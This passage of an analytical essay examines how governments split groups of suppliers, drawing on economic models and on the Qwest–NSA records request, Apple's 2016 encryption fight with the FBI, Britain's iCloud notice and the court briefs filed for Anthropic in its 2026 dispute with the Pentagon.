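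Private parties use the same tactic. Che and Spier (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, showed that a defendant can get several plaintiffs to settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and that the problem gets worse as the number of plaintiffs grows. They found that plaintiffs can do better by making payments to one another. Suppliers could do the same. The second and third would lose 20 between them, so they could afford to outbid the government's offer of 11 to the first. But the government could then make its offer to the second or third instead, so all three would need an agreement that covered every later offer.

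So far the government has only paid suppliers to accept. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) classifies ways an outsider can stop a group from cooperating, including bribes, penalties and sabotage of communication between members. A penalty lowers the payment the government needs to make. If the government imposes a penalty of k on any supplier that refuses, the first will accept for slightly more than 10 − k. With a penalty of 8, a payment just over 2 is enough, and with a penalty of more than 10, no payment is needed. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the government with a penalty of this kind, while Lin's ruling would largely limit it to rewards.

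Posner and colleagues also discussed when divide-and-conquer is good for society. Antitrust authorities use it when they offer immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. Each member then has a reason to confess before the others, and customers benefit when the cartel breaks up. Whether the government does harm by splitting AI companies therefore depends partly on whether their joint refusal protects the public or only the companies.

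### What makes a group harder to split

A promise of equal terms removes much of the discount. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examined what happens when a buyer cannot offer different parties different contracts. In the three-supplier example, a government that pays one supplier 11 would have to pay all three the same, and the total of 33 is more than the 30 they lose. Offering each supplier 1 could still succeed if each expected another to accept, so the promise protects suppliers best when they can also coordinate their refusals.

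The promise has to cover what suppliers receive as well as what they may bid for. If all three can bid on the same terms for a single contract worth 11, only one can win it, and that supplier has the same reason as before to abandon the others. Hegseth's order of January 2026 likewise put the same clause in every AI contract but did not make the contracts equally valuable.

A supplier that the government cannot replace is in a much stronger position. In Chen and Zápal's model, some customers are so large that the firm cannot keep its competitor out without them. The firm has to compensate such a customer in full, because that customer's refusal is enough to let the competitor in. If paying that much isn't worthwhile, the large customer doesn't sign and the competitor enters. The smaller customers may still sign for nothing, which leaves them stuck with the higher price. Similarly, smaller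 AI companies could give up their limits for little in return while the government was still failing to persuade the supplier it needed most.

Anthropic may have been close to irreplaceable in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to compel it to supply Claude. But being hard to replace protected Anthropic only until the Pentagon installed substitutes, which it had largely done by September.

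A supplier that refuses one customer's demands also loses less business if it can sell the same system to banks, hospitals and other governments. Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic would have cut off many of those other customers.

But having more buyers also means more parties could pay a supplier to drop the limit. They may be slow to pay, because buyers can free ride just as suppliers can. If three government agencies each value the limit's removal at 6, none will pay just over 10 for it alone, even though together they would gain 18. A central order like Hegseth's avoids this problem by making one official responsible for the whole department's demand.

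### Secret offers and the Qwest case

In the three-supplier example, the second and third suppliers accept 1 because they can see that the first has been offered 11. If each supplier can see only its own offer, the government is tempted to save the 11 and claim that another supplier has accepted. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can be part of a stable outcome when everyone can see them, but not when the offers are secret and a supplier that gets an unexpected offer assumes that the others' offers have not changed.

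Secrecy is still risky for the suppliers, because the result now depends on what each believes about the others. If each believes that another has already given in, all three will accept 1, so the government may no longer need the expensive first payment. During the Anthropic dispute, employees of rival AI companies warned in an open letter about being divided in this way.

Telephone companies faced a secret request of this kind after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In May 2006, USA Today reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had asked the largest American carriers for their customers' calling records without a court order. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth agreed. Qwest, which provided local service in 14 western states, refused. The sources said the NSA told Qwest it was the only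 large carrier still refusing, and suggested this could hurt its chances of getting classified work.

In effect, the NSA was telling Qwest that it was already in the right-hand column of the three-supplier table, where refusing achieves nothing. Qwest could not easily check this because the requests were secret. The comparison isn't exact, since Qwest's refusal still kept its own customers' records from the NSA, whatever the other carriers did.

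In 2013 the US government acknowledged that the NSA had begun collecting telephone records in bulk in October 2001, on the president's authority. The evidence that Qwest refused to take part comes from USA Today's sources and from a public statement by the lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, its chief executive at the time. The lawyer said Nacchio had refused after learning that the government had no warrant and did not intend to seek one. It is less certain which other carriers took part in the early programme. Verizon and BellSouth denied the report, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that either had a contract with the NSA to supply the records.

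Nacchio also claimed that the NSA punished Qwest for refusing. In court papers made public in October 2007, he said that at a meeting on 27 February 2001 the NSA made a request he considered improper, and that it then withheld valuable contracts from Qwest. If this were true, the case would be an early example of a government using its purchasing to punish a company that refused a request. But Nacchio made the claim while defending himself against charges of insider trading, for which a jury convicted him in April 2007. An expectation of winning secret contracts would have helped explain why he was optimistic about Qwest when he sold his shares. The meeting also took place more than seven months before the acknowledged programme began, so the request may have been for something else. No court decided whether the NSA had retaliated, and Qwest could have lost the work for ordinary commercial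 reasons.

Qwest refused, unlike the last supplier in the example, which accepts for almost nothing once it believes the limit has collapsed. According to his lawyer, Nacchio thought handing over the records would break the law. That risk would have remained even if every other carrier had agreed. The example leaves out the harm a supplier may suffer by accepting. If each supplier would lose a further 5 by accepting, perhaps through lawsuits or angry staff leaving, the government would have to pay slightly more than 15 to the first supplier and slightly more than 5 to each of the others, or about 25 in total. A government can also reduce this harm by changing the law. In 2008 Congress gave telephone companies that had helped the NSA after the 2001 attacks retroactive protection from lawsuits.

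## Why rivals backed Apple in the 2016 encryption dispute

In 2016 the FBI made its demand of Apple in open court, whereas the NSA had approached telephone companies in secret. Dozens of technology companies, including some of Apple's direct competitors, filed briefs supporting Apple. Although the demand concerned encryption rather than AI, these competitors also had to decide whether to defend a rival that had refused the government.

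### One locked phone

On 2 December 2015, Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people and injured 22 in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone, which belonged to the county health department. Investigators could lawfully search it, but they didn't have the passcode. Guessing was risky and slow because an iPhone can erase its encryption keys after ten wrong guesses and imposes longer and longer waits between attempts.

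On 16 February 2016 the FBI asked a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, to order Apple to help, and she did so the same day. The order required Apple to supply software that would disable the automatic erasure, let the FBI enter guesses electronically and remove the added delays, according to *Apple v. FBI*, a case history by EPIC, a privacy group that backed Apple. The FBI could then try every combination. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities and the phone's hardware needs about 0.08 seconds to check each one, so a full search would take roughly 13 minutes.

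The FBI needed Apple because iPhones run only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. Pym told Apple to make software that would run only on Farook's phone, and she allowed the search to take place at an Apple facility. Apple could tell the government what the work would cost, and it had five business days to object.

She acted under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Apple and the FBI disagreed about whether courts could also use the act to make a company create something new. Digital Trends' *Who's with Apple*, which quotes from most of the briefs, reports that thirty-two law professors told the court they had found no case in which a judge had used the act to make an outside company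 design software.

### Why Apple said every iPhone was at risk

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter to customers saying that the order would set a "dangerous precedent". Apple argued that a tool for breaking into one iPhone would endanger all of them, because someone could steal the tool or a court could order Apple to use it again.

Seven security specialists supported the technical side of this argument in the *Brief of Amici Curiae iPhone Security and Applied Cryptography Experts* (2016). They wrote that the software would be expensive to build but then "trivial" for Apple to adapt to other iPhones. They also expected criminals and foreign governments to try to steal it, and warned that people who stopped trusting Apple's updates might stop installing security fixes.

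The danger of theft was probably smaller than this suggests. A thief who altered the software to work on another phone would invalidate Apple's signature, so it would not run. The thief would need Apple's signing key to sign the altered version, and losing that key would have been just as dangerous before the order.

Repeated orders were a more serious danger. Once Apple had written the software, it would struggle to argue in later cases that doing so was too great a burden, and adapting it to another phone would take little work. The FBI was already seeking a similar order for a different iPhone in Brooklyn. *Silicon Valley firms rally behind Apple in FBI encryption battle* (The Guardian, 2016) reported that Apple also feared China would use the American order to justify its own demand.

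### What the companies told the court

Apple (2016) published a list of its supporters as their briefs came in. Fifteen companies signed the most prominent brief, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Cisco, Yahoo, Snapchat and Box. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, and Nest, which belonged to Google's parent company, also signed, so the brief represented 13 independent businesses.

TechRadar's *From competitors to allies* quotes the fifteen companies as saying that they "often compete vigorously with Apple – and with each other." They said they were speaking with "one voice" because the case was so important to them and to the customers who trusted them with their data. They also said they had no sympathy for terrorists and supported lawful investigation of the attack.

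The companies backing Apple argued that the All Writs Act fills small gaps in a court's powers and does not give courts a general power to redesign products. They said the FBI wanted to make companies modify products "in ways that are contrary to their core values" (CNNMoney, *Who's with Apple and who's with the FBI*, 2016). They accepted that their own engineers could probably build less secure versions of their products, but argued that "Box would not be Box; Gmail would not be Gmail". They also argued that computer code can be a form of expression, so an order to write it would force Apple's engineers to speak against their will.

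Another 17 companies, including Airbnb, eBay, LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter, filed a separate brief about the precedent the case could set. They said that once Apple had written the code, the government could make the company use it "over and over again". They also thought companies would spend less on security if a court could order them to undo it. *Big Tech Companies Rally Behind Apple* (Hackett, 2016) quotes their complaint that the FBI was asking the court "to do exactly what Congress refused to do". A 1994 law required telephone companies to build in wiretapping capability but exempted information services like Apple's. The FBI had since campaigned unsuccessfully to extend the law. Apple's supporters took this as a sign that Congress had decided against such a power. Its opponents could reply that Congress had never dealt with a locked phone.

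AT&T and Intel each filed alone and were more cautious. Both said that Congress, rather than a court, should decide whether the government could demand this kind of help. That position supported Apple's request to cancel the order, but it would not have helped much against a new law requiring the same thing. It also made a broad alliance easier to build, because a company could accept it without agreeing with Apple about encryption.

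Several trade associations also filed briefs supporting Apple. One group of associations and small firms warned that companies without Apple's resources would give in rather than risk contempt of court. Apple could afford to fight, which made it an unusually good test case for them.

### The case for the FBI

Elmer-DeWitt (2016), in *Who's for Apple and Who's for the FBI*, found far fewer filers on the government's side than on Apple's. The government's filers were relatives of victims, the San Bernardino County district attorney and two coalitions of police and prosecutors' groups. None was a technology company.

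The relatives admitted that the phone might contain nothing new. But they asked, "What if there is evidence pointing to a third shooter?" and worried that others might die because nobody had looked. The district attorney, Michael Ramos, argued that Apple was infringing crime victims' rights under California law. He also suggested, without offering evidence, that Farook might have used the phone to plant a "lying dormant cyber pathogen" in the county's systems. The California State Sheriffs' Association's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2016) left the legal argument to the federal government.

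James Comey, the FBI's director, made the more general case to Congress that week when he said of technology companies, "It's not their job to watch out for public safety." The facts favored the FBI because the phone's user was dead, its owner was a public agency, and a judge had approved a search of one device after a mass murder. If courts could never order this kind of help, Apple's design decisions would put some evidence beyond the reach of any warrant. But the FBI's legal theory had no obvious limit that would confine it to one phone, and the companies focused on that.

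### Why so many companies joined

The companies were partly protecting themselves. On 1 March, two days before the briefs were due, Reuters reported that Brazil had jailed a Facebook executive because a court there wanted WhatsApp data. Microsoft was fighting the Justice Department over emails stored in Ireland. A ruling against Apple would have given the US government another way to pressure Facebook or Microsoft.

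Exposure to the same kind of order does not predict very well which companies signed on in support of Apple. Kickstarter, Meetup and Squarespace all did, though they had little encryption that the FBI would want to break. Samsung, Apple's largest competitor in smartphones, had more to fear from the precedent, but it is not named on Apple's list of supporters. It supported Apple only through its membership of CCIA, according to AFP's *Tech rivals join Apple's legal fight against FBI* (2016). Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile had not taken a position by the deadline. As telephone companies, they already had to build wiretapping into their networks, which may have left them with less to lose, but the same was true of AT&T, which backed Apple.

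Rivals also backed Apple partly because none of them could take over business it lost by refusing. In the rule for one company's decision, *g*, the gain from a competitor's punishment, was close to zero. If Apple had lost the dispute, customers might have trusted iPhones less, but the same precedent would have threatened Google's phones.

Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft sold to federal agencies, and AT&T had worked closely with the NSA, but all four filed in support of Apple under their own names. Oracle and IBM, also large government suppliers, left the filing to their trade association, BSA. The FBI wanted a court order and was not threatening anyone's contracts, so the harm from annoying the government (*c*) was probably small. The case is therefore weak evidence of how many companies would have spoken up if the government had been ready to punish them by withholding contracts.

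Appealing to customers was another reason to join. Many of the companies announced their filings in blog posts and on social media, which would have been unnecessary if they had cared only about persuading Pym. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of Box, said the FBI's demand "undermines our collective trust in technology". The number of signatures also suggests that companies valued signing in itself. Suppose that one brief would have been enough, and that the burden of signing was only a thousandth of what a company would gain from an Apple victory. Diekmann's formula for uncoordinated volunteers then predicts six or seven signers, whether 32 companies or 100 could have signed, but the two joint briefs had 32. The companies may have thought that more signatures would impress the court, but many probably also wanted credit with customers.

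Some evidence counts against the customer explanation. Poll results on whether Americans sided with Apple or the FBI varied with the wording of the question, so supporting Apple was not an obvious way to win customers. Amazon had recently removed an encryption option from its Fire tablets because, it said, customers weren't using it. It promised to restore the option only after complaints that same week.

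The FBI had also made the dispute public by asking the court to unseal the papers and alerting the press. Competitors could read the order and see one another taking sides. Microsoft's chief lawyer, Brad Smith, told Congress a week before the deadline that the company would file in support of Apple, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, Tech Giants File Brief in Support of Apple in iPhone Case*. That made it safer for others to follow. Still, the fifteen-company brief was one of the last to appear on Apple's list. By then a judge in the Brooklyn case had ruled for Apple, and the fifteen companies cited that ruling. Some may have waited for a sign that Apple could win, but Microsoft had committed before the ruling, and companies had little reason to file before the deadline.

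These conditions all held at once, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much each contributed. The effect of having no contract to win is especially hard to test, because no company had one to win, including those that stayed silent. Still, this seems to be the most important difference from the Pentagon dispute. Both disputes involved publicity and a shared legal threat, but in 2016 no competitor had to give up a sale to help Apple.

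### The question the courts never answered

The Brooklyn case concerned an iPhone belonging to a suspect in a drug investigation. On 29 February, magistrate judge James Orenstein refused to order Apple to unlock it. He held that the All Writs Act did not let a court give the government a power that Congress had considered but not granted. Other magistrate judges, such as Pym, could consider his reasoning but did not have to follow it.

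Pym never had to decide whether she agreed. On 21 March, the day before her hearing, the government asked her to cancel it because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into Farook's phone. A week later the government said the method had worked and withdrew its request for Apple's help. The FBI declined to tell Apple how it got in. Jonathan Zdziarski, one of the seven security specialists, had already said publicly that the FBI didn't need Apple, although he had a different method in mind. In April the government also abandoned its attempt to overturn the Brooklyn ruling, after someone gave investigators the passcode.

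Apple never had to write the software, but its supporters did not get the legal protection they had asked for. Neither case produced a decision that would stop the government from seeking the same kind of order against another company. No one can know whether the briefs would have changed Pym's mind. They may have made the government less eager for a ruling, but it no longer needed one once the FBI had gained access to the phone.

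### Britain's demand for encrypted backups

Apple faced a similar demand in Britain nine years later, this time in secret. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the UK government had ordered Apple to keep the ability to read users' iCloud data anywhere in the world. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means to help with surveillance warrants. Keenan and Basri (2026) explained in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice does not itself authorise surveillance, and that the company may not reveal it without the government's permission.

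The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's own devices, where Apple cannot access them. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain that month and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025, which gave competitors their first official confirmation that there was a case to join.

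WhatsApp applied to join Apple's case on 11 June. Its head, Will Cathcart, said the case "could set a dangerous precedent" and that WhatsApp would fight any attempt to weaken its own encryption, The Record reported. The companies had made much the same argument in 2016. WhatsApp competes with Apple's messaging service and was again acting partly to protect itself. The tribunal refused the application on 23 July, according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a timeline by Privacy International, one of the campaign groups that brought their own case against the government.

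WhatsApp is the only other technology company in that timeline that filed an application. This fits the view that publicity had helped in 2016, but secrecy makes the silence of the others hard to interpret, because a company that had received its own notice could not say so and might have stayed quiet for that reason. The tribunal's refusal also gave others little encouragement to apply.

In its dispute with Britain over iCloud, Apple's strongest support came from the US government. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop a demand that would have reached Americans' data. By October the Financial Times had reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, and that Washington was no longer pressing it to back down. The second order reportedly covered only British users. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights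 the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, described Britain as having excluded Americans and tried again. Whether or not British officials intended it, narrowing the order separated Apple from the US government, because it gave Washington what it most wanted and left Apple to contest the rest.

The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. It concerns whether the law lets the government regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. The government's answer resembles the Pentagon's complaint about suppliers with a veto. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that decisions about public safety must be made by elected governments and independent judges,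 "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The spokesperson compared access to online data with a judge's power to authorise a search of a suspect's home or car.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that Apple had received a notice. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), inferred that the government had authorised earlier press briefings about it, so hostile actors would learn little from official confirmation. They kept the contents secret and did not decide whether the notice was lawful. They recorded that the parties were aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November, new users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). It remained available elsewhere.

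## Who filed court briefs for Anthropic, and what they defended

Many people and groups filed court briefs supporting Anthropic in 2026, but very few were rival companies filing in their own names. The support came mainly from trade associations, employees of rival companies, and outsiders such as former judges and civil liberties groups. By contrast, thirteen independent businesses had signed the most prominent brief for Apple ten years earlier. Many of Anthropic's supporters defended its right to disagree with the government without being punished, or their own business with the Pentagon, while fewer defended the two safety limits themselves.

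### The companies that filed in their own names

Digital Watch's *Anthropic lawsuit gains Big Tech support in AI dispute* lists Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among the companies that filed briefs, but the court dockets, which record every filing, don't match that list. In the San Francisco case, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* shows twelve briefs filed by the 13 March deadline, including one from Microsoft but none from Google, Amazon or Apple. In the Washington case, the Clearinghouse lists filings up to 26 August, and none is from Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or OpenAI in its own name.

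Google and Amazon, both investors in Anthropic, appear on the San Francisco docket only because Anthropic named Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates in a disclosure statement. The press report may also have confused the companies with the Chamber of Progress, a policy group that did file. According to Digital Watch, its funders include Google, Apple, Amazon and Nvidia.

One of these companies may have filed a brief later in San Francisco. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says "private companies" were among those who filed briefs there before the final judgment, but doesn't name them.

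Google and Amazon are difficult cases for the rule about when a company defends its competitor. They develop their own AI models and could win work that Anthropic loses, but they also own part of Anthropic and sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Their net gain from Anthropic's exclusion (*g*) should therefore be smaller than OpenAI's. If they stayed out of the early stages, the more likely reason is the harm the government could do to them (*c*). They may also have thought that a judge would discount a brief from an investor.

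### Microsoft's request for a pause

Microsoft (2026) submitted its brief on 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued. Microsoft competes with Anthropic and owns a large stake in OpenAI, but it also builds Anthropic's technology into products it sells to the Pentagon, and the brief is mostly about those products.

The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude, but its designation took effect for contractors immediately. Microsoft said it would have to identify which contracts involved Anthropic's products, rebuild the affected products and confirm that the new versions still met the contracts' requirements. If a product had no workable substitute for Claude, the supplier would need a waiver or a change to its contract. Microsoft also said it didn't know whether its staff could still use Claude for tasks incidental to a Pentagon contract.

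Microsoft's brief asked only for a temporary restraining order, which would suspend the designation for existing contracts while the court considered the case. Microsoft presented this as an extension of the government's own policy, since Trump and Hegseth had allowed time for a transition. The brief questioned whether the 2010 statute suited a contract dispute with an American company, but made no free-speech argument and did not accuse the government of retaliation.

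Microsoft endorsed two limits on AI. The first, that AI should not be used "to conduct domestic mass surveillance", matches Anthropic's first limit. The second, that autonomous machines should not be able to "independently start a war", is much narrower than Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons. A drone that chose and killed its own targets in a war that humans had started would break Anthropic's limit but not Microsoft's.

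Microsoft added that the government already accepted its position, which made the endorsement safer but avoided the main disagreement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier writing such limits into a contract, and Microsoft did not argue that suppliers should have that power.

To show that a settlement was possible, the brief said that other companies had recently negotiated new terms with the Pentagon on these issues, and it cited OpenAI's account of its deal in a footnote. This helped the argument for a pause but was awkward for Anthropic, because a judge might wonder why Anthropic could not accept similar terms. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei had called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

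Microsoft's position fits the rule for one company's decision. If losing Claude hurts Microsoft's products more than Microsoft gains from Anthropic's lost business, *g* is negative. In the earlier example, a company with *g* = 40 gets 6 from defending its competitor, while a company with *g* = −20 gets 0.1 × (100 + 20) = 12. Microsoft also had some control over *c*, since a brief that praises the military's mission and asks for time is less likely to anger the Pentagon than one that accuses it of violating the Constitution.

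Lin moved directly to a preliminary injunction hearing without issuing a restraining order, and on 13 March Microsoft filed again for that hearing. Her injunction of 26 March granted much of the pause Microsoft wanted, but only under the 2010 statute. Microsoft did not file in the Washington case, where the designation under the 2018 act remained in force. It later signed its own agreement with the Pentagon.

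### Employees of OpenAI and Google

More than 30 employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief within hours of Anthropic's lawsuits, even sooner than Microsoft. The signers, who included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, acted in a personal capacity, so the brief did not commit their employers.

Nolan quotes their warning that punishing Anthropic would harm American "industrial and scientific competitiveness". By then, nearly 900 employees of the two companies had also signed an open letter about the safety limits themselves, urging their own leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting.

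The employees had different incentives from their companies. A new Pentagon contract benefits a company's shareholders first, although many employees own shares too. The government cannot designate an individual researcher a supply chain risk, but a researcher who publicly criticises a deal may damage their standing at work. By signing, the employees probably told the court something that Anthropic could not, because they understood the technology and worked for companies that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

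The brief is less clear evidence of Google's or OpenAI's position. Dean is senior enough that his signature suggests Google was willing to tolerate the brief. But Google could let him sign and still truthfully tell the Pentagon that it had taken no side.

### What the trade associations left out

Four associations filed together in San Francisco on 13 March: TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), CCIA and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). TechNet has more than 100 member companies and SIIA has nearly 400. Their lead lawyer, Warrington Parker of the firm Crowell & Moring, was also Microsoft's.

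The Industry Trade Associations (2026) argued that the Pentagon had turned a contract dispute into a national security finding without following the steps that Congress required. They said they had not come to court "to opine on the merits of any particular AI safety restriction". They accepted that the Pentagon "may contract with providers on whatever terms it prefers" and can buy from companies willing to meet those terms.

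A court could therefore accept everything in the brief and still let the Pentagon drop every supplier that keeps a safety limit. Lin's final judgment left the Pentagon free to do so.

The narrow argument may have been the only one the associations' members could all support. Some associations represent both companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms and companies that might refuse them, but almost any contractor could want protection from sudden blacklisting. AT&T and Intel took a similarly narrow position in 2016, when they said Congress should decide the encryption question.

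The associations were also defending their members' business. They asked whether a cloud company that hosts Claude alongside dozens of other models would have to stop offering it even to customers with no connection to the military. They said many companies could not tell which parts of their software Claude had helped write. They also pointed out that the council of agencies that normally reviews supply chain threats had produced only three exclusion orders, all against Acronis and its affiliate.

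Before Anthropic sued, some of the associations tried to settle the matter privately with the administration. On 4 March, TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and the Business Software Alliance (BSA) wrote to Trump asking him to use the normal procurement process. BSA, which had filed a brief supporting Apple in 2016, did not sign the later brief for Anthropic.

In June the Industry Trade Associations (2026) returned with a broader argument about contract terms. Since 1994, federal law has required agencies to buy commercially available products where practicable, largely on ordinary commercial terms. The associations argued that if the Pentagon could threaten a designation whenever it disliked one of those terms, no supplier could rely on its standard contract.

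This argument came closer to defending Anthropic's limits, since they were among its contract terms. But it would protect a restriction on copying software just as well as one on autonomous weapons. The preference for commercial products also applies only as far as practicable, so the Pentagon could reply that a term that might interfere with combat is not practicable for an army.

By June the associations could also describe how the designation was affecting their members. Some contractors said officials wanted them to start complying within days or weeks, before the 180-day deadline. Contractors had to check whether Claude had been used anywhere in their work, even if the delivered product did not include it. The associations also cited press reports that the department had expanded its own use of Mythos, Anthropic's latest model at the time, while the case continued.

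The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents app developers, filed separately in March and again in June, when it submitted its *Amicus Brief of ACT in Support of Summary Judgment* (2026). Its members are often much smaller than Microsoft or Google and have little prospect of taking over Anthropic's Pentagon work, so *g* is close to zero for them.

### Outsiders who defended the limits

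People and groups with no AI products to sell came closest to defending the limits themselves. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, filed the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) to introduce a brief on the importance of guardrails on AI use in domestic surveillance. A group of Catholic theologians and ethicists told the court that Anthropic's position conforms with Catholic teaching, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

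Other outside groups focused on retaliation. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute, the Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. In their March brief, they called the designation "a potentially ruinous sanction" and warned that companies would become afraid to express their views. This argument does not depend on whether Anthropic's limits are wise, and it would equally protect a company that the government punished for saying the military should have no limits on AI.

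Nearly 150 former judges argued more narrowly that courts should not defer to the executive just because it invokes national security (Foretek, 2026, *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*). Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote about the scope of the supply chain statutes. Former military leaders and national security officials also filed briefs, and some warned that companies would avoid defence work if they feared punishment for raising concerns.

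These supporters came from more than one political camp. They included Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, which campaigns against government waste. The Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations (2026) criticized the Pentagon but filed in support of neither party.

The government had much less outside support in Washington, where Thayer's was the only brief accepted on its side. But the government did not need outsiders to explain its military concerns, because the Pentagon could do that itself.

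### Who returned at each stage

Twelve groups filed briefs for Anthropic in March, when it asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation. All twelve filed again for the main argument in April, along with three new filers: the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, the Faith Family Technology Network, and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, who filed with the Institute for Security and Technology.

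In the second round, the four trade associations expanded their brief from 2,459 words to 5,961, while the employees filed one of exactly the same length as before. The former service secretaries also filed again, but the title of their April brief did not include the retired senior officers who had joined them in March, and there is no explanation in the docket.

In June, several of the same groups, including the four associations, ACT and the free-speech coalition, filed again in San Francisco to support Anthropic's request for a final judgment. The former judges, who had not filed there in March, joined them on 26 June. So did the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, which announced its filing in Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026).

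Anthropic then lost in the D.C. Circuit on 25 September. CCIA criticised the ruling the same day in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) and published its longer analysis a week later. When Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, Law360 reported new filings from Panetta, former national security officials and the Catholic theologians, none of whom sell AI to the Pentagon.

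Microsoft did not file a brief in the D.C. Circuit, although Anthropic was asking that court for the same kind of pause Microsoft had requested in San Francisco. Its absence is more informative than silence at a later stage would be, because it could have reused much of its earlier brief. The associations filed in both courts. Microsoft may have felt it had already made its point, or it may have preferred to let the associations continue the argument while it negotiated with the Pentagon.

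### The law firms in 2025

American law firms faced a similar choice a year before Anthropic's dispute. On 6 March 2025, Trump signed an executive order against Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. The order directed agencies to suspend the security clearances of the firm's lawyers, restrict their access to federal buildings and end government contracts with the firm. Agencies also had to make their contractors disclose any business with Perkins Coie, which gave those contractors a reason to find other lawyers.

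More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie that April, but none of the 20 largest American firms by revenue did, and few of the 100 largest did. Nine large firms instead made agreements with the administration, promising a total of about $940 million in free legal work. They were Paul Weiss, Skadden, Willkie Farr & Gallagher, Milbank, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman and Cadwalader. Of the nine, only Paul Weiss had already received an order, and Trump withdrew it after the firm settled.

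The largest firms had a lot to gain from a ruling against such orders, which under Olson's account of small groups might lead them to act first, but they also had the most to lose. Their corporate clients often need federal approval for mergers or have federal contracts, and could leave a firm the government disliked. Brad Karp, the chairman of Paul Weiss, told his colleagues that competitors had tried to recruit the firm's lawyers and win its clients while it was under the order. Smaller firms had less federal business at risk and less chance of taking clients from Perkins Coie. A brief with more than 500 names also made it harder for the government to single out one signer.

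Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey sued over the orders against them and won in the district court, and the government appealed. In the Anthropic dispute, WilmerHale later represented Anthropic and Perkins Coie represented the free-speech coalition.

| | Apple, 2016 | Perkins Coie, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Obtained an order to write software | Restricted the firm's clearances, access and contracts | Excluded its products from military systems and told agencies to stop using them |
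| Support from companies or firms in the same industry | More than 30 technology companies, including Google and Microsoft | More than 500 law firms, but none of the 20 largest | Microsoft in San Francisco, with most other support coming through associations |
| What rivals could gain | Almost nothing | Clients and lawyers | Government contracts |
| What filers had to fear | Little direct punishment | An order against their own firm | Lost contracts or their own designation |
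| What happened in court | The government withdrew before a decision | The firm won in the district court, and the government appealed | Anthropic won in one court and lost in another |

Large competitors were most willing to sign in 2016, when both *g* and *c* were low. Both were probably high for the largest competitors in 2025 and 2026, so the three cases fit the rule but don't show which of the two explanations is right. The apparent silence of Google and Amazon is some evidence that fear of the government matters even to companies with a financial interest in the victim. The law firms that settled also suggest that this fear matters, since eight of the nine gave in before receiving an order.

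### Whether the briefs influenced the judges

In *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court*, Kearney and Merrill (2000) studied 50 years of Supreme Court decisions. They found that a side with one or two supporting briefs from outsiders tended to do somewhat better when its opponent had none, but a larger advantage did not bring more success. The briefs the Court cited were no more likely to be on the winning side than those it did not cite, so a citation is a poor test of influence.

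Collins (2004), in *Friends of the Court*, tested two explanations for why such briefs might work. A large number of filers could show judges that a decision will affect many people, or the briefs could give judges useful information. His results favoured the second explanation. If the same is true in lower courts, a long list of company names is less useful to a judge than one brief with facts that nobody else has supplied. The list may still matter outside the courtroom, because it shows the government and other companies who is willing to object in public. An association's brief is a weaker signal because it doesn't reveal how strongly each member supports it.

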